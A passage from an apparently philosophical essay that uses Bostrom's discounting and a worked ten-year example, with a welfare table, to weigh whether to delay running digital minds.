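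Only Bostrom's discount rate concerns timing itself. Some of his models include a pure time preference, often of 3% a year, because decision-makers may have one. The discount applies to the future years of people who already exist. If superintelligence would only lengthen lives, discounting favours a later launch, because the extra years are distant and count for less, while the risk of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. If superintelligence would also make life much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because the improvement counts for less the later it comes.

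None of the reasons given for or against delaying digital minds is that a digital life is worth more or less because of its date. Saad lists timing among the factors in designing a ban, meaning the best time to lift it given how the other factors are likely to change. He argues separately that earlier events are better if the past keeps existing, but the proposal doesn't use this argument, and it would make hardly any difference over a few decades.

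### A ten-year wait worked through

Suppose a company can run a million digital minds at a time, each for one year, and can keep doing so for a hundred years. A mind's life is worth 10 units if society treats it well and −10 if badly. If the company starts now, the chance of good treatment is 60%, so each mind has an expected welfare of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. Ten years of preparation would raise the chance to 75% and the expected welfare to 5 units.

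If the end date is fixed, the company has to stop a hundred years from now no matter when it starts, but if the end date moves with the start date, the company gets its full hundred years.

| | Expected welfare per mind | Total with a fixed end | Total with a moving end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2 | 100 million × 2 = 200 million | 100 million × 2 = 200 million |
| Wait ten years | 5 | 90 million × 5 = 450 million | 100 million × 5 = 500 million |

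On the total view, waiting is better in both cases. If the end date is fixed, waiting means ten million fewer lives, so it is worthwhile only if expected welfare per life rises by more than a ninth, from 2 units to about 2.22, which requires the chance of good treatment to rise from 60% to just over 61%. If the end date moves, any improvement is enough. On a person-affecting view, the improvement counts only if the same minds would run on either schedule. If the company would use new designs after ten years, waiting would make no particular mind better off.

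Waiting risks a permanent ban, but it still has the higher expected value unless the chance that the company never gets to start is above about 56% with a fixed end, or 60% with a moving end.

Growth in computing power has a larger effect. Suppose the end date is fixed, and that after ten years the company can run ten million minds at a time, whether or not it has already started. If it starts now and treatment never improves, it runs 910 million minds at an expected 2 units each, or 1,820 million units. If it waits, it runs 900 million minds at 5 units each, or 4,500 million. But if society would learn as much from the early minds as from ten years of preparation without them, starting now gives 10 million × 2 + 900 million × 5 = 4,520 million, which is slightly better. Only about 1% of the minds run in the first ten years, so the result depends mostly on whether people would learn faster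 how to treat digital minds well by living with a few of them or by preparing without any. We can't learn that from the survey.

The planner who discounts at 1% a year gets a different answer in one version of the example. Suppose that computing power stays the same, the end date moves with the start date, and the same stored programs would run on either schedule. Waiting to prepare would raise each mind's expected welfare from 2 units to 2.1. But after discounting, the planner values each later life at only 1.9 units, so she tells the company to start now.
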